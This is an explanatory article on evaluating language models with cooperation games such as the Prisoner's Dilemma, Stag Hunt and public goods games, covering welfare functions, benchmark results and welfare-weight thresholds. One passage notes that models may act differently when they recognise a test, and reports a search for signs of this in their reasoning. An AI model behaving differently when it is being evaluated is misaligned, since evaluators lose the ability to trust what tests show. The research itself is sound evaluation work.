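# Testing language models with games of cooperation: group welfare against self-interest

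## What can a game reveal about how a language model cooperates?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written requests in writing. Companies increasingly use these models as agents that shop, negotiate and settle disputes for people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives the example of Perplexity, whose shopping assistant completes purchases. These agents will meet people or machines that want something different. To find out how models behave in that position, researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They describe a game to a model, often one where the choice that is best for a player is bad for the group, and record what the model does.

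The work belongs to a field called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In this game two players each pick one of two actions, "cooperate" or "defect", at the same moment. The game then assigns each of them a payoff, which is simply a number for how well that player did, before anyone adds concern for the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs (Row's comes first in each cell):

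| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one point more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column. Two players who each look after their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

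Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy gives the highest payoff available, given the others' strategies. Mutual defection meets that condition because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation doesn't, because a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it isn't necessarily good for any player. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their actions.

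Economists use Pareto efficiency as a minimal standard for a good outcome. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Three of the game's four outcomes meet this standard, including the two in which one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Mutual defection does not, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The dilemma is that mutual defection is also the game's only stable outcome.

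The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) counts any game in which defecting alone pays more than mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual defection, which pays more than cooperating alone. Some theorists add that mutual cooperation must pay at least the average of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone (here 2 against 1.5), so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, ran the first well-known experiment in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. The players did not defect in every round. Nash, who read a draft of the report, replied that this didn't show defection to be irrational in a game played once. The same caution applies to language models,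 because a player who expects more rounds has a selfish reason to cooperate now.

### Three ways to score an outcome for the group

Pareto efficiency leaves a lot undecided. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that handing everything to one person usually counts as efficient. To rank the efficient outcomes, one needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everybody's payoffs into a single score. Researchers who test models mostly use three. For two players with payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ they are:

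- the sum, or utilitarian welfare: *u*₁ + *u*₂
- the minimum, or Rawlsian welfare (after the philosopher John Rawls): whichever of *u*₁ and *u*₂ is smaller
- the Nash product, or Nash welfare: (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the players get without an agreement

Suppose two players can settle on one of three deals, and both get 0 if they settle on none. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

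| Deal | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6, 3 | 9 | 3 | **18** |
| C | 4, 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Each function ranks a different deal first, and Pareto efficiency can't decide between the three deals because all of them are efficient. The sum ignores how payoffs are divided, so in Endriss's example it ranks payoffs of 101 and 0 above payoffs of 50 and 50. The minimum ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off player. The product grows with the total but shrinks towards zero when one player gains almost nothing, so it tends to be a compromise between the other two.

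The product also ranks the deals the same way when one player's payoffs are measured in different units. For example, doubling the second player's payoffs changes the deals to (10, 2), (6, 6) and (4, 8). The sum is now 12 for all three, and the minimum favours B instead of C, but the product still ranks them B, C, A. This makes the product attractive when nobody knows how to compare one party's points with another's. The deal that maximises it, the Nash bargaining solution, is a common benchmark for negotiation.

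The formulas vary slightly between studies. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) uses the average instead of the sum and takes a root of the product, but neither changes the ranking. The choice of baseline, which is subtracted from each player's payoff, can change it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which is based on the board game Diplomacy, subtracts a "disagreement point" for each player. (The game's "Welfare Points" are individual payoffs, not social welfare as meant here.) *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each player's lowest payoff anywhere in the game.

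In simple symmetric games, the choice among the three functions makes little difference in practice. Cobben and colleagues wrote a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) with 1,535 two-player scenarios, and found that the three functions give the same best outcomes in 90% of them. All the disagreements arise in Chicken, a type of game where both players crash if neither gives way. In Chicken, the sum is often as high when one player gives way as when both do, while the other two functions rank only the outcome where both give way as best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, all three functions rank mutual cooperation first, but they don't all rank the other outcomes the same way. The sum ranks a lopsided outcome (3 points in total) above mutual defection (2), and the minimum ranks it below.

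### Which games bring the conflict out

For most of its history, AI research on games favoured contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. The players' combined payoff never changes, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient and no move can help the group. A model playing them never has to choose between its own interest and the common one.

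An observer cannot tell a wholly selfish player from a wholly altruistic one in a game where all players' payoffs rise and fall together. The best outcome for one player is the best for all, so both would make the same moves. The players may still fail to coordinate, but *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this as a particularly easy case that sidesteps the much harder problems of cooperation. Trust and the temptation to break a promise can arise only when there is some conflict of interest.

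That leaves general-sum games, in which the total is not fixed and players can gain together. These include games with shared goals, but the useful ones for this purpose are what Dafoe and colleagues call mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Such games are not unusual. If we consider only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 different games for two players with two actions each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues counted citations in 2020, about 10–15% of the multi-agent references in machine-learning papers were to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

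A general-sum game need not be a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. In a Stag Hunt, for instance, each player can hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or settle for a smaller prize alone. Both do best by hunting the stag together, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other player rather than selfishness. This difference matters when researchers add up scores across games.

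Nearly all of these tests of cooperation use what theorists call *non-cooperative* games, a term that regularly causes confusion because it describes the rules, not how the players behave. In a cooperative game, as Nash used the term, players may communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions will form and how their members should divide the proceeds (the core and the Shapley value are two of its answers). In a non-cooperative game, each player acts independently and the parties cannot make binding agreements, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a non-cooperative game, even though one of its actions is named "cooperate". It remains one if the players can talk beforehand, provided that they are free to break their word. Nash also suggested connecting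 the two theories by writing the steps of a negotiation into a larger non-cooperative game as moves.

### How researchers run a test

The model receives the rules of the game in a prompt. Affonso prints a sample from a study of 25 models and 38 games, for round seven of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives the points for each combination of "Option J" and "Option F", lists what both players chose in the first six rounds, and ends with a request for a choice. The neutral labels avoid the loaded words "cooperate" and "defect". After the model names an option, a program calculates the payoffs and adds the round to the history in the next prompt.

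Other researchers present the game as a story. In one scenario from Cobben and colleagues, the model reads the thoughts of a defence minister who must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision. The story conveys which outcomes are better and worse for each side, and the researchers keep the numerical payoffs hidden and use them for scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. More complex games require more detailed answers. Mukobi and colleagues give the model the rules of Diplomacy, recent messages and orders, and the state of the board, and the model returns private reasoning, military orders and messages for the other players.

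A small detail in the prompt can determine what a game tests. Tewolde and colleagues instruct every model to maximise its own points. A model that defects under that instruction is following it, so its defection is poor evidence of what it would do without the instruction.

In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself; in cross-play, it plays against different models. Affonso uses both, and adds opponents that follow a fixed rule, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking of models. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, a model that always cooperates earns 2 a round in self-play, and one that always defects earns 1. But if each spends half its rounds against a copy of itself and half against the other, the cooperator averages 1, because it gets nothing from the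 defector, and the defector averages 2.

Neither figure is the "true" one because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, a player's performance in a general-sum game can be measured only relative to a population of other players. Self-play is cheap to run and attributes the result to one model's choices, but a trusting model never meets a player that would exploit it. When Cobben and colleagues mixed their models, the rate of group-best choices fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

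### Being able to cooperate and being inclined to

A player may fail to reach a good joint outcome because it can't find one, or because it prefers something else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Capabilities include spotting a deal that benefits everyone and drafting a contract that binds players to it. Propensities include valuing fairness and bearing grudges. Mukobi and colleagues set out to measure cooperative capabilities by the social welfare that players attain. That is a reasonable measure, but it also depends on the players' propensities.

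In GT-HarmBench, the benchmark of Cobben and colleagues, an average score hides differences in how two models cooperate. Averaged over all its games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each made the group-best choice 63% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, however, GPT-5.2 did so 59% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 18%. In the Stag Hunt scenarios, the rates were 31% for GPT-5.2 and 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash seems well able to find the group-best outcome when that outcome is also in its own interest, but mostly doesn't choose it when that means sacrificing some of its own payoff. GPT-5.2's results are harder to interpret, because its low Stag Hunt rate may come from caution about the other player rather than selfishness or a lack of ability.

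A model can also seem cooperative because it reasons poorly. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, cooperated about half the time in most of their one-shot dilemmas, while newer models almost always defected. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation need not reflect concern for the other player. Affonso found a similar ambiguity in Claude Opus 4.6, which still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when no punishment could follow. Affonso takes this as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not be disposed to reason backwards from the end of the game.

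Even so, some evidence suggests that models with similar skill at coordinating can differ widely in their willingness to cooperate. In Affonso's data, scores for coordination (matching another player's choice) ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while rates of cooperation (giving something up) ran from 1.5% to 71.5%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of games in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, also gives some support. Agents that grew more cooperative gave cooperative arguments for their choices far more often than agents that drifted into defection (a gap of 63 percentage points), and the reasoning model o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is weaker evidence than behaviour across several games, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice.

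Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, doubts that further rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma will help much. Models have probably seen the classic games in their training data, their behaviour shifts with irrelevant details of wording, and they may act differently when they recognise a test. The worry about wording is well founded. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in their pure coordination scenarios, the models' performance fell by 10.5 percentage points, so part of their apparent skill was a shared habit of picking the first option. The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning and found signs of test recognition in only 0.34% of samples, though a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

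Tilli would rather test one property at a time, such as trustworthiness or the ability to spot mutual gains, across many different tasks, and use whole games only to check predictions. Tilli acknowledges that a badly chosen list of properties might make the work obsolete. Careful design can also partly separate skill from motive within a game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes situations where an agent reaches its own goal only by finding a mutual gain, among background players who follow set patterns such as naive altruism or stubbornness. A selfish but skilful agent would cooperate there, so failure points to a lack of skill. Opponents that always defect can show whether an agent stops cooperating when it is exploited. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because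 few people would deploy an agent that keeps cooperating with whoever exploits it.

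## How much must a player value others' payoffs before cooperation is its best choice?

Defecting is the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a player who cares about nothing except its own payoff. Suppose instead that the player values each unit of another player's payoff at some fraction *w* of a unit of its own. It then ranks outcomes by a weighted payoff:

own payoff + *w* × (sum of the other players' payoffs)

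The number *w* is the player's welfare weight. A player with *w* = 0 is selfish, and a player with *w* = 1 counts everyone equally, so it ranks outcomes by the sum of all players' payoffs. A player with a negative *w* would give up some of its own payoff to lower others' payoffs. Changing *w* changes how the player ranks the outcomes but not the game.

Cooperating usually costs the player something and gives the others something. It is the better choice when the others' gain, multiplied by *w*, exceeds the player's own cost:

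*w* > (own cost of cooperating) ÷ (others' gain)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so cooperation is the best choice if the player values the other's points more than half as much as its own. Like the sum of payoffs, this threshold of 1/2 depends on the units, so doubling the other player's numbers would halve it.

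### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In most versions of the game, the cost and the gain depend on what the other player does. Game theorists write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation), *R* for mutual cooperation (the reward), *P* for mutual defection (the punishment) and *S* for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff), with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives both players *R*, and defecting gives the player *T* and the other *S*. Cooperating is better when

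*R* + *wR* > *T* + *wS*, which means *w* > (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*)

Against a defector, cooperating gives the player *S* and the other *T*, and defecting gives both *P*. Cooperating is better when

*S* + *wT* > *P* + *wP*, which means *w* > (*P* − *S*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

Three sets of payoffs, all of them genuine Prisoner's Dilemmas for selfish players, give quite different results:

| *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Game for weights in between |
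|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (none) |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Chicken |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 | Stag Hunt |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both thresholds are 1/2. A player that gives the other player's payoff a weight below 1/2 should always defect, and one that gives it a higher weight should always cooperate. At exactly 1/2, the player is indifferent.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can value the other's payoff enough to cooperate against a defector but not against a cooperator. Suppose two players each give the other's payoff a weight of 1/2. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 4.5, so each would defect. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5, so each would cooperate. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, as in Chicken. If one cooperates and the other defects, neither has a reason to change, and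 the pair gets 5 points in total instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. Some concern for others may therefore not be enough for mutual cooperation, and in certain games it even lowers the total.

Payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0 reverse the order of the thresholds. A player with a weight of 1/2 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (6 against 5) and to defect against a defector (4.5 against 2.5). This is a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Cooperating is better only if the player thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above 2/3. At a weight of 1, a probability above 1/4 is enough, so concern for others reduces the trust required but doesn't remove the need for it.

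Even a player with *w* = 1 should not cooperate with a known defector in this last game, with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0. Cooperating would give the player 0 and the defector 5, a total of 5, while defecting would give each of them 3, a total of 6. For cooperation to match defection, the player would have to value the other's payoff one and a half times as much as its own. Some researchers define social dilemmas to exclude such cases. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, require that each act of cooperation raise the total whatever the others do, and this game does not meet that requirement.

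The kind of gap between the thresholds depends on whether a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator (*T* − *R*) than it loses by being exploited (*P* − *S*). Weights in the gap turn the game into Chicken if the gain is larger and into a Stag Hunt if the loss is larger. The thresholds coincide only when the two amounts are equal.

### Larger groups

In a public goods game, each of *n* players decides how much money to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by some number *k*, larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides it equally. Each unit that a player puts in comes back to every player, including the contributor, as *k*/*n* units. The contributor therefore loses 1 − *k*/*n*, and the other players together gain (*n* − 1) × *k*/*n*. Dividing the loss by the gain gives the threshold:

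*w* > (*n* − *k*) ÷ (*k* × (*n* − 1))

Tewolde and colleagues use a version with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. If only one player holds back, that player gets 2 and the others get 1 each. The formula gives a threshold of 1/2. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this threshold is the same whatever the others do, because each unit contributed changes the payoffs by the same amount. A player with a constant weight therefore contributes either everything or nothing.

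Larger groups can make cooperation harder or easier, depending on how the benefit of a contribution changes with group size. If the multiplier stays at 1.5, more players share the same total benefit from each contribution, and the threshold rises from 1/3 with two players towards 2/3. If each unit contributed always returns half a unit to every player, the threshold falls from 1/2 with three players to 1/10 with eleven, because each contribution then helps ten others. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) reports the same contrast between the public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma for many players, in which each cooperator gives a fixed benefit to every other player.

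The pot can also have diminishing returns. In an example from Willis and colleagues with four players, contributions are multiplied by 3 up to a certain amount and by 2 beyond it. A player should start contributing at a weight of 1/9 but should contribute everything only above 1/3. Between those weights, its best choice is to contribute only up to the amount where the multiplier drops.

Willis and colleagues also looked for thresholds in games too complex to solve with algebra. They trained small neural networks (not language models) to collect rewards in simulated worlds, starting with selfish agents and gradually raising the weight they gave to others' rewards. In a seven-player game about harvesting apples, the group's average reward was 295 at a weight of 1/3, jumped to 540 at 2/5, and rose no further at higher weights. That looks much like a threshold, although the estimate is based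 on five training runs per weight and assumes the agents learned to play well.

### When cooperation only moves money

In Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, an investor decides whether to invest, and a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, both get 10. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the trustee gets 20.

Sharing takes 10 from the trustee and gives it to the investor, so the threshold weight is 1. A trustee with a weight of 0.99 should keep all the money, as a selfish one would, and a trustee with a weight of 1 is indifferent. The total is 20 whether or not the trustee shares, and a player with a weight of 1 or less has no reason to give up a point unless someone else gains more than a point.

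If nobody invests or shares, both players get 4. If the investor invests and the trustee keeps everything, the investor loses 4 and the trustee gains 16, so an investor with a weight above 1/4 should invest even if it expects nothing back. Two players with a weight of 1/2 would therefore raise the total from 8 to 20 but leave all of it with the trustee, which most people would hesitate to call a success for cooperation. A trustee who shares must care about how the players divide the total, and a single constant weight can't represent that.

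### Weights that depend on who is ahead

Economists have proposed several ways to add a concern for fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), players dislike unequal outcomes, and usually dislike them more when they are the ones with less. For two players, with payoffs *x* for the player and *y* for the other, the player's utility (how good the outcome is in its own eyes) is:

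- *x* − α × (*y* − *x*) if the player is behind
- *x* − β × (*x* − *y*) if the player is ahead

The number α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much it dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At β = 1, it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make someone who is ahead lose 1.25 dollars.

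Keeping everything is worth 20 − 20β to the trustee and sharing is worth 10, so sharing is the better choice when β is above 1/2.

Rearranging the formula shows that a player who is ahead acts as though *w* were β ÷ (1 − β), which exceeds 1 once β exceeds 1/2. A player who is behind acts as though *w* were negative, at −α ÷ (1 + α). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator comes out ahead, so β governs that decision, and cooperating is better when β is above (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *S*). This is equivalent to the earlier threshold for *w*. For payoffs of 3, 2, 1, 0, it is β > 1/3, which corresponds to *w* > 1/2. Cooperating against a defector both costs points and puts the player behind, so an inequity-averse player never does it. All three Prisoner's Dilemmas in the table above therefore become Stag Hunts when β is high enough, including the one that a constant weight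 turns into Chicken.

In the public goods game, a player is willing to contribute alongside other contributors if β is above 1 − *k*/*n*. But it dislikes falling behind those who hold back, so a few selfish players can stop the rest from cooperating. When each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player, nobody contributes in equilibrium if more than a quarter of a player's fellow players are sure to contribute nothing. Fehr and Schmidt collected experiments with 1,042 people and found that 73% contributed nothing in the final round, when others had no later round in which to reward generosity. If players can pay to punish each other, the same dislike of falling behind supports cooperation, because it makes the threat to punish free riders credible.

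Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, doubted that people try to reduce inequality as such. In their model, a player's utility is a mix of the two payoffs:

(1 − weight) × own payoff + weight × other's payoff

The weight on the other player's payoff is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when it is behind, and it shrinks if the other player has behaved badly. The two shares add up to 1, so a share of ρ corresponds to *w* = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), and likewise for σ. Competitive players have no positive weight in either position. Inequity-averse players have a positive ρ and a negative σ. Players with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences have a positive weight in both positions, but a larger one when ahead.

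To tell these types apart, they ran 29 small games with 467 participants. In one game, a participant could choose 400 for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other. An inequity-averse person would never choose the second option, since it costs them money and creates inequality, yet 48% chose it. Across all the games, participants made 35% of the sacrifices that fit social-welfare preferences but not inequity aversion, and 8% of those that fit inequity aversion but not social-welfare preferences. The comparison isn't fully fair, because the sacrifices needed to reduce inequality were larger on average. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that people care mainly about inequality.

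Charness and Rabin then estimated a single set of weights for all participants. The share was about 0.42 when a player was ahead, which corresponds to a *w* of roughly 0.74, and close to zero when a player was behind. It fell by about 0.1 after the other player had misbehaved. These averages hide large differences between people and depend on the choice of games, but they suggest why people contribute so little in public goods experiments. In several of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt list, with four players and half a unit returned to each, a constant weight of just 1/3 would have justified contributing everything, but 65% to 84% of people contributed nothing. Those people may still have cared about others in general, because somebody who contributes while others hold back ends up behind, where people's concern for others appears to be weakest.

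Charness and Rabin also give a version for larger groups that mixes a player's own payoff with the sum and the minimum of all payoffs. A trustee who cares only about its own payoff and the sum still won't share, but one who puts more weight on the minimum than on its own payoff will. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a similar mixture for artificial agents, combining a linear weight on others' rewards with a preference for fairness.

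### Social value orientation: concern as an angle

Psychologists often describe concern for others as an angle. Imagine a graph with a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis. The person's social value orientation, θ, is the direction in which they would most like to move. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the usual formula, in which a person weights their own payoff by cos θ and the other's by sin θ. Dividing the second by the first gives

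*w* = tan θ

An angle of 0° means caring only about oneself, 45° means caring about both people equally, and 90° means caring only about the other person. The threshold of 1/2 in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game corresponds to about 26.6°.

Researchers measure the angle by asking people to divide money. The most common test now is the Slider Measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). It has six main items, each offering a range of ways to pay oneself and another person. Researchers average each person's payments across the six items and subtract 50 from both averages. The angle's tangent is the other person's result divided by one's own. Scores above 57.15° are classed as altruistic, scores from there down to 22.45° as prosocial, scores down to −12.04° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. The results are fairly stable, as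 41 of the 46 people who took the test twice landed in the same category both times.

The tangent of a Slider score can't be compared directly with the thresholds above. Murphy and colleagues note that the items cover only part of the graph, which squeezes the scores together, so that even a perfect altruist scores 61° instead of 90°. The score also hides most differences between players who put a constant weight *w* on the other's payoff. One item runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 85 for each. Choosing the equal division lowers one's own payoff by 15 and raises the other's by 35, so a player with a constant weight would choose it if *w* is above 15/35 (about 0.43) and would otherwise keep the full 100. Over all six items, such a player scores at most 7.8° for any *w* from 0 to 0.41, and 37.1° for any *w* from 0.43 to 1. The test thus separates low from high concern well,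 but it gives the same score to players with *w* = 0.45 and *w* = 0.95, although only the second should cooperate in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game. Scores in between come from people who pick intermediate divisions, which a constant weight would hardly ever lead them to do.

For groups of more than two, the weight must also be corrected for group size, because *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) applies sin θ to the average of the other players' payoffs, not to their sum. The weight per person is then tan θ ÷ (*n* − 1), so an agent at 45° in a group of four has a *w* of 1/3. If each unit in a common pot returns 0.4 units to every player, *w* in a group of four must exceed 1/2 before contributing is the best choice. This agent would contribute nothing, even though each unit it contributed would raise the group's total by 0.6.

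Language models can act on a social value orientation profile when a prompt supplies one. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found that models given more prosocial profiles were generally less likely to stop a game early and take the larger share.

### How much concern a game demands

Apt and Schäfer turn the question around and use the required concern to describe the game instead of the player. They add a fraction *a* of everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The "selfishness level" of a game is the smallest *a* at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, that payoff now counts 1 + *a* times and each other player's counts *a* times. Therefore

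*w* = *a* ÷ (1 + *a*)

A selfishness level of 1 corresponds to a weight of 1/2, and an infinite level means that no weight below 1 is enough.

The level is the amount a player would gain by deviating from the group's best outcome, divided by the amount the group would lose. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a defector gains 2 and the total falls by 1, so the level is 2 and *w* is 2/3. In the 5, 4, 3, 0 game, a defector gains 1 and the total falls by 3, so the level is 1/3 and *w* is 1/4. If players have several ways to deviate, the level is the largest of these ratios.

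These weights are the thresholds against a cooperator. The selfishness level doesn't depend on the threshold against a defector, because it requires only that the best outcome be *one* of the equilibria. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the 5, 4, 3, 0 game at every weight up to 3/2, even though the game looks easy by this measure. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be best for the group, but found that this often gives an infinite level even for simple coordination games.

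Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter standard, under which cooperating must be the best choice whatever the others do. They ask what share of its own rewards each player can keep, while giving the rest to the others, and still meet that standard. The players are selfish and bound by a contract, but the arithmetic is the same as for a welfare weight. Each player can keep up to two thirds of its rewards in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game and up to three fifths in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

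A game can have an infinite selfishness level even when selfish play reduces group welfare only slightly. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite level in a version of the tragedy of the commons, where players choose how much of a shared resource to use and everyone's benefit per unit shrinks as total use grows. The group does best when players use half the resource in total. At that point, using slightly more barely reduces the group's total payoff but noticeably raises the user's own, so any player who gives others' payoffs a weight below 1 will use more. Two players with a weight of 1/2 would use 57% of the resource and still get 98% of the best possible total, compared with 89% for two selfish players.

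The same degree of concern can thus appear in print as several different numbers:

| How the study describes concern | Conversion to *w* | Value when *w* = 1/2, two players |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff plus *a* × everyone's total (Apt and Schäfer) | *a* ÷ (1 + *a*) | *a* = 1 |
| Share *s* of own reward kept, rest split among the others (Willis and colleagues) | (1 − *s*) ÷ (*s* × (*n* − 1)) | *s* = 2/3 |
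| Angle θ, applied to the others' average payoff | tan θ ÷ (*n* − 1) | θ = 26.6° |
| Dislike β of being ahead, two players (Fehr and Schmidt) | β ÷ (1 − β), only when ahead | β = 1/3 |
| Share ρ on the other's payoff when ahead (Charness and Rabin) | ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), only when ahead | ρ = 1/3 |

### Which strategies count as cooperative?

In all the models, a player who cares enough about the other's payoff should cooperate with a cooperator. The models differ on what a caring player does when it expects the other to defect. The following table applies the thresholds to five players in the three Prisoner's Dilemmas.

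| Player | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight, *w* = 0.6 | always cooperates | cooperates only with a defector | cooperates only with a cooperator |
| Constant weight, *w* = 1 | always cooperates | always cooperates | cooperates only with a cooperator |
| Inequity-averse, β = 0.5 | cooperates only with a cooperator | cooperates only with a cooperator | cooperates only with a cooperator |
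| Social-welfare preferences, ρ = 0.5, σ = 0.25 | cooperates only with a cooperator | always cooperates | cooperates only with a cooperator |
| Average participant of Charness and Rabin | cooperates only with a cooperator | cooperates only with a cooperator | cooperates only with a cooperator |

For a player with *w* = 1, the cooperative strategy is to choose whatever raises the total payoff. This usually means cooperating unconditionally, but in the 5, 4, 3, 0 game it means defecting against a defector. An inequity-averse player's cooperative strategy is to match the other player's choice and, in the trust game, to share equally if β is above 1/2. Under Charness and Rabin's model, the strategy is to help when the sacrifice is reasonable, especially if the other player has less, and to help less readily after the other player behaves badly.

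A researcher who counts every defection as selfish will therefore misjudge some of these players. A language model that defects against an opponent who always defects may be selfish, inequity-averse, or trying to maximize the total in a game where cooperating would lower it. Varying the payoffs can help separate these explanations. If a model cooperates with a known defector in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game but not in the 5, 4, 3, 0 game, it is behaving like a player who cares about the total, and inequity aversion can't explain the difference.

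## Can valuing others' payoffs leave the group worse off?

A group whose members care about one another can do worse than a group of egoists. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, notes that concern for others reliably helps only when each player's best action is the same whatever the others do. In other games, concern also changes which situations players will accept, which threats they will carry out and how much others try to extract from them.

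### Getting stuck in a bad equilibrium

In an invented example, Ana lives next to North Road and Ben next to South Road, and both drive to the same town. Either road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two. Each driver can also use the other's road, but reaching it takes an extra 15 minutes. The best arrangement is for each to use the nearer road, so that both trips take 10 minutes.

Now suppose each is using the farther road, so both trips take 25 minutes. If only Ana switches to North Road, she shares it with Ben, which shortens her trip to 20 minutes and lengthens his to 35. A selfish Ana switches anyway, Ben then does the same, and both get to town in 10 minutes. But if Ana values Ben's minutes more than half as much as her own, she stays where she is, because switching would shorten her trip by 5 minutes and lengthen his by 10. Ben reasons the same way, so their consideration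 for each other keeps both trips at 25 minutes.

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is 1 for the selfish drivers, whose only equilibrium is the best outcome, and 50/20 = 2.5 for the caring ones. For a class of games, it is the highest ratio that any game in the class can reach.

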